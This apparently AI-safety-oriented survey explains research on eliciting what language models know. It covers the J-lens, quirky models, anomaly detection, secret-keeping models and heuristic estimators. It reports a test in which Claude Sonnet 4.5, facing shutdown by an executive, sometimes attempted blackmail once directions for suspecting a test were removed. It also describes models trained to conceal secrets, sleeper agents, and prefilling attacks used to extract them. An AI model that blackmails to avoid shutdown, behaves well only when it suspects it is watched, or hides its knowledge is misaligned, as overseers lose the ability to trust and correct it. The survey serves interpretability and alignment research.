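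If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer helped a great deal in predicting whether an edit would succeed, but the tracing result for that fact added very little. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

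An edit can succeed at many places in the network because it installs a new association strong enough to override what the rest of the network supplies. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can determine the answer, but not that it did so before the edit.

Later reviewers have drawn different conclusions. Sharkey and colleagues take the work on single layers as a sign that layers are too coarse a unit for dividing up a network, and cite evidence that some representations span several layers. Zhang and colleagues, writing for engineers, still cite Meng and colleagues' results as a reason to edit the weights that appear to hold particular facts. Such editing may be good enough for someone who only wants the model to give a different answer, but it does not help much in finding out what the model originally believed.

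### Features for known and unknown names

Models also seem to represent whether they recognise a name, separately from what they know about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this in Google's Gemma 2 models, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Zhang and colleagues give its training loss as

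‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and a lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features at once. No one tells the autoencoder which features to find, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to.

Some of the features responded to names the model knew and others to names it did not, across athletes, films, songs and cities. Ferrando and colleagues added the directions for these features to the activations of the chat model. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse to answer questions about well-known subjects, while adding the "known" direction made it invent details about nonexistent subjects it would normally have refused to answer questions about. The directions also affected the attention heads that usually carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. These heads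 perform the extraction stage in Geva and colleagues' account.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the ones for declining, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

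The same error can occur without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers' explanation is that recognising his name switched off the model's refusal, even though it did not know his papers. These case studies cover only a few prompts, so they do not show how often invented answers arise this way, but they do show that recognising a name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. An active "known" feature is therefore better evidence that the model is ready to answer than that its answer will be right.

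### The J-space

These experiments all begin with a particular fact or type of name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked more generally for representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says now and later in the text. For layer ℓ they computed

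J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at that layer and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that says how much each number in the later activation would move if someone nudged each number in the earlier one. They averaged it over token positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. On a single text, the matrix would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it was making of the concept there, and averaging leaves mostly the general tendency.

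Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The lens scores an activation against every direction and lists the tokens that score highest. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and treats middle-layer activations as if they were final ones. This works reasonably well in late layers but badly in earlier ones.

The J-space consists of the activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. Its contents are meaningful from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the lens just shows the next word.

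When Sonnet 4.5 is asked to think of a sport and then name it, the lens shows "Soccer" just before the model answers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. They also swapped intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps with randomly chosen substitutes produced the answer that matched the substitute 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

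These successes might mean only that the J-space is one of many places where an intervention works. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it. They then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the swaps with each part. For naming something the model had thought of, the table gives the share of swaps that put the new item among the model's five most likely answers. For two-step questions, it gives the share that made the new answer the most likely one.

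| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space contained only 6–7% of the variation in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second, yet it accounted for most of the effect. The last row shows that the rest of the representation had almost no effect when the researchers kept the relevant J-space contents at their original values, so most of its effect had come from changing the J-space later in the computation. This comparison is better evidence than the swaps alone because it tests whether the effect could come from outside the J-space.

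### What a model can use without reporting it

The model does not need the J-space for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

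The separation was cleaner for the length of a line. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have been tracking the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and an intervention that changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same intervention now changed its answer to 65.

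This is partly encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge. The count was guiding the model's behaviour in a form the model did not report, and asking for the count was enough to bring it into a form the model did report. However, in the Spanish experiment, the model reported a different language from the one it kept writing in. The researchers caused this mismatch, so it does not show that training would produce one. But it does show that a model can act on one version of a fact and report another, which is the possibility the diamond example depends on.

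Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space, but the TriviaQA result suggests that this is too simple. The model may still be able to recognise a correct answer when it can no longer produce one, a gap that Gekhman and colleagues also found.

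The J-space can also contain an assessment that the model does not write down. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions associated with being in a test, it sometimes attempted blackmail, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on suspecting a test. Nanda is more cautious, because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and whether it writes that word can affect everything it writes afterwards. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model did not attempt blackmail even when it wrote nothing about a test.

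### How far the J-space results extend

Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing. He and two junior colleagues tried to replicate parts of the study in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. They replicated the results on concepts shared between languages, and swaps weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction. They could not replicate the results on planned rhymes and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this may be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

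A model might answer a two-step question without taking two steps. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it could combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capital cities, and get "Paris" without using "France" as an intermediate step. Swapping "France" for "China" would still change the answer, because it would change the general direction. If this explanation were right, swapping the answer itself should work just as well at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which supports two real steps. But in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs, like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Until someone tries harder questions, the evidence for two steps comes mainly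 from the Claude models.

The lens also favours some features over others. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) derive that it tends to pick up what they call coherent features, which are roughly directions where a small change grows in a consistent way as it passes through the layers. They confirmed this on small models of a process whose hidden states were known, where changing a feature's coherence changed the lens's response as they predicted. A concept missing from the lens's output may therefore still be in the activation. They take no position on whether coherent features form a workspace.

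Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens can only list single tokens, so an idea like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some ideas may not appear at all. They add that the lens doesn't show how the words fit together, and as Chalmers argued, finding the concepts is not enough. If a lens on the vault's predictor listed "diamond", "robber" and "gone", the owners would not know whether the system thought the robber had taken the diamond or whether it was considering what a worried person would say.

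### Many explanations for one network

Interventions can also support the larger claim that researchers have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Researchers usually describe this mechanism as a circuit, a set of components and connections within the network. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still behaves the same way when everything outside the circuit is replaced or removed. More than one circuit, or more than one interpretation of the same circuit, may pass this test.

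Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which gives "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit had many different interpretations. When they instead started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network, several incompatible algorithms matched its internal states, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

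A hand-built example shows how this can happen. Take inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and let

u = a + b

v = max(0, a + b − 1)

The network outputs "yes" if u − 2v is greater than 0.5. With one input on, u is 1 and v is 0, so u − 2v is 1 and the output is "yes". With both on, u is 2 and v is 1, so u − 2v is 0 and the output is "no". On one interpretation, u is the number of inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 from it if v indicates that both are on. On another, u only indicates whether *at least one* input is on, so 1 and 2 mean the same thing, and the network outputs "yes" if u indicates at least one and v does not indicate both. The interpretations differ on whether the network uses a count, but they predict the same final answer for any combination of u and v that a researcher copies between runs.

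Larger models may be less ambiguous than this one, and more demanding tests can rule out some explanations. In this example, checking the exact value of u − 2v instead of the "yes" or "no" would distinguish the two interpretations, because copying u = 2 into a run with one input on raises the total from 1 to 2. The J-space experiments similarly ruled out some alternatives by comparing the depths at which swaps took effect. However, an exhaustive search for rival explanations is impossible in a model the size of Claude, so nobody knows how many remain.

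Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique, so long as it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. This fits Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. It also suits a programme like ARC's, which scores explanations by the numerical estimates they support. The reply works less well when the goal is to learn what a model believes, because two explanations can give identical predictions about its answers but differ in what knowledge they attribute to it.

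## Tests on models trained to conceal what they know

Researchers can score a method for finding out what a model knows only by checking its results against an independent record of the model's knowledge, which nobody has for an ordinary model. They therefore train models to withhold or contradict a piece of information in known circumstances, confirm that the models can still use it, and count how often the method recovers it.

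### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 24 + 31 = 65 true and 24 + 31 = 55 false. In another, he calls a city a regional capital if it is the region's largest city, which is often correct. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models.

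To test a probe, Mallen and colleagues trained it on activations from Alice prompts only, then applied it to Bob prompts. In Alice prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that does perfectly in training could be reading either one. In Bob prompts the two come apart. They measured the outcome as

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

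The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob prompts, measured against the correct answers. A probe that follows Bob's answers therefore scores about 0, and one that ranks statements as well as the ceiling probe does scores 1.

The best probe, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder version of the test, it trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then had to classify the hardest quarter of Bob's. There the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the probe's AUROC 0.79, so it recovered about 75%. (These figures come from the latest version of the paper, and earlier versions give others.)

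So the models' activations usually still contained the correct answer when the models gave the wrong one. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels in Bob prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the hard questions, against 0.867 in Alice prompts, so almost none of the information was lost. The 75% measures how well someone can find that information without labels from situations where the model is untruthful, as the owners of the vault would have to.

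Probes on middle layers tended to keep tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe. This rule doesn't require labelled Bob examples.

The averages combine quite different results. In the harder test, the best probe recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication but 40% for science questions. The measure is of little use for capitals and book authors, because the models had barely learned Bob's errors and so there was little gap to recover.

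CCS, which needs no labels, recovered 54% when it trained on Alice's easy questions. Its appeal is that it can also train on questions nobody can answer, but when Mallen and colleagues added those, it recovered only 15%. Varying the wording of the prompts also cut its result for one model, Mistral 7B, from 67% to slightly below zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. However, CCS rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, so its accuracy on Alice's questions was a good guide to its accuracy on Bob's.

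### Detecting when a model answers differently

A probe gives an answer to each question. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is less ambitious and only flags cases where the model seems to be working in an unusual way. It needs examples of normal behaviour but none of abnormal behaviour.

Mallen and colleagues built a simple detector of this type. For each prompt they collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list x. From Alice's easy questions they computed the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. They then scored each new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

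d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is ordinary distance with each direction rescaled by how much the normal examples vary along it. Suppose two unrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 4, and a new prompt is 3 above average on the first and 4 above average on the second. Its distance is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. Most of that comes from the first entry, even though its deviation is smaller, because it normally varies less. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

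That figure is less impressive than it looks because, as EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, later pointed out, a detector could get a perfect score just by registering which of the two names was in the prompt. EleutherAI then made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's normal examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used only other names. On Mistral 7B, the original method did significantly worse on this version. The best replacement averaged 0.87 using normal examples alone, or 0.94 if it could also analyse the unlabelled test prompts as a batch, but waiting for a batch would be too late to catch the first harmful action.

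Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the tests on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC across all their detectors and the highest AUROC any detector reached.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
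| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The "best" columns are optimistic, since Johnston and colleagues could identify the best detector only by looking at the test labels. Some of the failures, however, were due to the models or the datasets rather than the detectors. Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the hemisphere, science and implication tasks, so there was nothing to detect. The population and science datasets were also flawed, because nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones false. Neither problem affected the sentiment task, where the models behaved quite differently for the two kinds of name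 but the average detector was still at chance.

Trying more detectors did not help much. Johnston and colleagues measured distances between activations, looked at sparse autoencoder features, and estimated how much each attention head contributed to the choice between "Yes" and "No". Scores from different activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 or higher across datasets and layers, so the detectors mostly captured the same distinction. The attention-head estimates were more independent, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

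It is also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. On modular addition, Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet the average detector scored 0.88. The detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. Both results fit a detector that picks up an unusual way of reaching an answer, but they fit equally well with one that picks up whether the model classes the name as Bob-like, a distinction it learned in fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues consider these methods weak detectors that may be useful when little is at stake. That seems fair, and anyone quoting the 0.95 should include the later results.

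### Secret words, hidden instructions and the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models in three settings to use a piece of information but refuse to reveal it. These models differ from quirky models, which give wrong answers but were not trained to deny having the right ones.

The Taboo model, which first appeared in a workshop paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from 300 conversations containing hints. A second model receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and follows it without revealing what it says. The instruction might be to write the answer as a telegram, for example.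 A third model has learned from 500 examples that its user is a woman (or, in another copy, a man). It recommends a woman's daily iron intake to a user who has not mentioned gender, but when asked the user's gender, it says it cannot tell. Each model used its secret about as well as an unmodified model given the secret in its prompt, so the models did know what they were concealing.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange, with help from one elicitation method at a time. For the hidden instruction, it made five guesses. GPT-4 rated how similar each guess was to the instruction, and the highest rating was the auditor's score.

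The most effective methods used only the model's input and output. In prefilling, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message, on the theory that fine-tuning teaches only the assistant character to keep the secret. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, these methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and for gender, where guessing would be right half the time. They did less well on Taboo, because the training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. Asking for the word in another language raised the success rate notably. Showing the model many examples of assistants giving away secrets had little effect.

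Methods that read the internals were less effective but did help. Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the tokens that the logit lens found in a middle layer, or the most distinctive sparse autoencoder features. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to reply, this improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. When they took the same readings from the unmodified model, the improvement disappeared except for a slight benefit on Base64, which that model could already partly decode. The readings therefore reflected something that fine-tuning had added. The readings were less useful on direct questions, plausibly, as Cywiński and colleagues suggest, because a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret, leaving nothing in the activations to read. An investigator using these tools should probably make requests that depend on the secret rather than ask for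 it directly.

Looking inside models may still be necessary, because prefilling produces a continuation whether or not the model has a secret, and in these tests the researchers knew there was one and could check the guess. Cywiński and colleagues also concede that a person might uncover these secrets through a longer conversation, with no special method. Their comparison still sets a useful standard, since a method that requires access to activations should work better than writing the first three words of the reply.

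### MechELK

In a more recent preprint, *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) claim much better results from model internals. They combine sparse autoencoders, patching and steering into a procedure that locates knowledge, verifies it and then brings it out in the model's answer. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and its tests need to be examined before its numbers are considered.

Park and colleagues use three benchmarks. The first is TruthfulQA, which does not involve planting knowledge in a model, so a wrong answer may only reflect ignorance. The second has the same name as the quirky models but a different design. Park and colleagues describe it as 1,200 factual questions with models trained to answer incorrectly, and do not mention the 12 datasets or the switch between Alice and Bob. They also credit CCS to Mallen and colleagues, but Burns and colleagues developed it. The third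 is a set of 400 scenarios about deceptive models. Park and colleagues assembled it themselves and describe it so briefly that a reader cannot tell what counts as a correct answer.

A worse problem is that the method requires the correct answer as an input, and a user who has that answer does not need to elicit it. The method looks for features that are more active when the correct answer follows the question than when a wrong one does. It keeps those that make the correct answer more probable, adds them to the activation, and counts a success if the model then gives the correct answer. Someone who entered "Madrid" as the capital of France could follow the same steps and collect features that make "Madrid" more probable. Meng and colleagues' edits could similarly make a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so steering a model towards an answer does not show that the model knew it.

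Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for CCS, but their main results average about 83.4% and 74.0%. They also describe a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, when it is 55%. The circularity is a more serious problem than these errors, because it would make even consistent figures uninformative about hidden knowledge.

### Why planted knowledge may be easier to find

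Fine-tuning a model to hold a secret can leave traces that would be absent if the model had acquired the secret in an ordinary way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning in seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The differences on the first few tokens of a text were enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. When they removed these traces, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, which suggests that the models had overfitted to examples that all concerned one subject. Mixing in unrelated text during fine-tuning greatly weakened the traces, though the model then sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

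In Cywiński and colleagues' study, the ranking of methods depended partly on how the secret was trained into the model. In the first version, methods that read the model's internals did best on Taboo. The researchers came to think that the training had made those methods unrealistically effective, so they added unrelated conversations to the training data, ten for every one about the secret. In the revised version, prefilling methods did best in all three settings.

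Quirky models show a milder version of the same effect. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and makes a small, restricted change to the weights. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the share of the gap recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69%. Results may also not carry over between kinds of planted behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used simple probes to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions, but it was much less effective on quirky models, averaging 0.64 on Mistral.

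All of these models learned their behaviour in a single round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of the errors or refusals that researchers wanted. A model might instead learn to conceal something over a long course of reinforcement learning because concealment earned it higher ratings. Cywiński and colleagues expect that such a secret could be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read. Prefilling might also stop working if concealment were no longer confined mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. Nobody has shown either effect, but success on the present test models gives little reason to rule them out. Failure on these models is more informative, because a detector that misses Bob's crude rule for judging product reviews is unlikely to detect subtler deception.

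More realistic training would still leave the human simulator problem, because researchers can score a method only on questions whose answers they know.

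## How heuristic arguments estimate a quantity without proof or sampling

Nobody has a complete list of what a model knows, but some questions about a network have exact answers that don't depend on human judgement, such as its average output over a stated range of inputs. Proving the value of that average would be infeasible for most large networks, and sampling estimates it without showing what produces it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a third method, based on how mathematicians estimate quantities they cannot calculate.

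### Twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but it is easy to estimate how common they are. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a number near one million has about a 0.072 chance of being prime. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, the chance of both would be 0.072², or about 0.0052.

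Whether n is prime affects the chance that n + 2 is prime. If n is a prime above 2, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. Both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 only if n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens a third of the time, rather than the (2/3)² = 4/9 expected if the events were independent. So we multiply the estimate by (1/3) ÷ (4/9) = 3/4. Larger primes give smaller corrections of the same kind.

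| Fact taken into account | Correction | Estimate near one million |
|---|---|---|
| How common primes are | none | 0.0052 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 0.0105 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 0.0079 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 0.0074 |
| Divisibility by 7 | × 35/36 | 0.0072 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | × 0.966 | 0.0069 |

The last figure fits counts of actual primes, though it remains unproven. Christiano and colleagues call the rule behind the first row the presumption of independence. Under this rule, someone who knows nothing about how X and Y are related estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revises the estimate if anyone finds a relation. Terence Tao had described the rule in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim it as new; they aimed to formalize it.

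The rule can go badly wrong. It gives the same first estimate of 0.0052 for the pair n and n + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, since a stretch of numbers may happen to contain more or fewer twin primes than expected. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that a relation nobody has noticed will overturn the estimate. The rule's probabilities cover only chance, so even a probability of 1 is open to revision.

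The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a less obvious example of failure. If cubes were scattered at random, the equation would almost certainly have solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Two further facts overturn the estimate: an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution can be proved to arise in this way from a smaller one. There are no small solutions, so there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

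Christiano and colleagues still think such reversals are rare. They sampled problems from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They assessed these arguments themselves, and they admit that without a formal standard they could not rule out spurious ones.

### The estimator G

A heuristic estimator, written G(Y | π), is a program meant to supply that standard. It takes an exactly defined quantity Y and a set of formal arguments π, and returns an estimate of Y. G always returns a best guess, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker can't confirm a statement until it receives a valid proof. Like a proof checker, G only processes the arguments it is given and does not find them itself.

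A later ARC paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), illustrates this with the sixth digit after the decimal point in each of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Let Y be the sum of these 20 digits. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The digit for √101 is 5 and the digit for √102 is 4, so

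G(Y | no arguments) = 20 × 4.5 = 90

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) = 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90

Arguments can change an estimate far more than this. Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), based mostly on work at ARC, estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. A grid is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and 3×3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already right, and treating only the row and column conditions as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

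Part of this enormous error comes from including six redundant conditions among the 18. If three boxes side by side are right, and two of the rows running through them are right, the third row must be right too. The same goes for columns. Dropping the redundant conditions raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still over 200 times too low. The accuracy of this kind of estimate depends on which relations someone has found.

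### Why sampling does not count as an explanation

Suppose the first ten square roots all had 9 as their sixth digit. Anyone who treated them as a sample would suspect a pattern and guess that all 20 digits total 180. The kind of estimator ARC wants would return 10 × 9 + 10 × 4.5 = 135, because nothing in those ten calculations bears on the other ten digits. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of estimator deductive, since it works from the definition of a quantity to its value. Sampling is inductive, since it assumes that unseen values resemble observed ones.

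Christiano and colleagues exclude sampling from heuristic arguments, even though they agree that 1,000 samples are often much more convincing than a heuristic estimate. Sampling gives the same answer even if someone has scrambled a program to hide how it works, so it can produce a good estimate without any understanding of the program. It is also impractical for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while an argument based on the program's structure can sometimes do it quickly.

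Deductive estimates are hard to define precisely, and Christiano and colleagues rely on examples instead of a formal definition. Banning randomness is not enough, because a program could test a fixed list of random-looking inputs and extrapolate from those. Checking every possible input is deductive, but they consider it a poor explanation because of its length, an idea ARC later developed into surprise accounting. The lack of a formal definition matters because the hope of learning *why* a network behaves as it does depends on the distinction between deductive estimates and extrapolation from tested inputs.

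### Two neurons

The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one neuron receives a number X drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and another receives −X. Their outputs, ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X), each average 0.399. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated average of their product is therefore 0.399² ≈ 0.159.

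The true average is 0 because X and −X are never both positive, so one of the outputs is always 0. If π is the observation that the two inputs are exact opposites, then G(Y | no arguments) = 0.159 and G(Y | π) = 0. A weaker relation would require a smaller correction. If the Gaussian inputs had a correlation of −0.5 instead of −1, the average product would be about 0.054.

Neurons in the same layer take their inputs from the same earlier activations, so such relations are common. An estimator for networks has to track them from layer to layer.

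### Mean and covariance propagation

Christiano and colleagues first worked with arithmetic circuits, which compute a result from their inputs by a series of additions and multiplications. The simplest estimator, mean propagation, carries only an average for each intermediate value. It adds averages at each addition, which is exactly right, and multiplies them at each multiplication, which presumes independence. Take the circuit

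(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The first bracket averages 0 and the second averages 1, so mean propagation gives 0 × 1 = 0. But both brackets contain z₂, and they tend to be large together.

Covariance propagation also records how each pair of values varies together. The average of a product is exactly the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance of the two brackets is 1 because they share z₂, so the new estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

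Longer circuits bring the presumption back in another form. Once x and y have been multiplied, the estimator needs the covariance of xy with every other value w, and that depends on how all three vary together. Covariance propagation treats the three as jointly Gaussian, which gives

Cov(xy, w) = mean(y) × Cov(x, w) + mean(x) × Cov(y, w)

The Gaussian is the distribution that assumes least beyond the given means and covariances. Christiano and colleagues add that if the real distribution is different, we usually can't tell whether the estimate will be too high or too low. In informal tests on small random circuits and shallow networks, they often found the results of covariance propagation much more reasonable than those of mean propagation. They could not prove any general advantage, and it is easy to build circuits where covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all.

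A circuit with a million values has about 500 billion pairs, so a faster method would track only the pairs that matter. The argument π can then be a list of pairs to track. But leaving pairs out can produce impossible estimates. Suppose a, b and c are three copies of the same standard Gaussian value. Then a − b + c equals that value, and its square averages 1. An estimator that tracks the covariance of a with b and of b with c, but not of a with c, estimates this average as 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, even though the average of a square can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues ran into the same problem with cumulant propagation, which extends the method to statistics beyond covariance.

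### Deduction and projection

Wu describes a general scheme, the deduction-projection estimator, of which covariance propagation through a neural network is a special case. The estimator alternates between deduction and projection steps. A deduction step calculates exactly how a layer changes the current description of the activations. The result is usually too complicated to carry forward, so a projection step replaces it with the closest description of a simpler type, and this approximation is the only source of error in the final answer.

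In covariance propagation the simpler type is a Gaussian. Suppose the activations at some layer have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying them by a weight matrix A and adding b gives

new mean = Aμ + b

new covariance = AΣAᵀ

Both are exact, and a Gaussian stays Gaussian. ReLU is where the shape changes. For a neuron whose input is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the average output is

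m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

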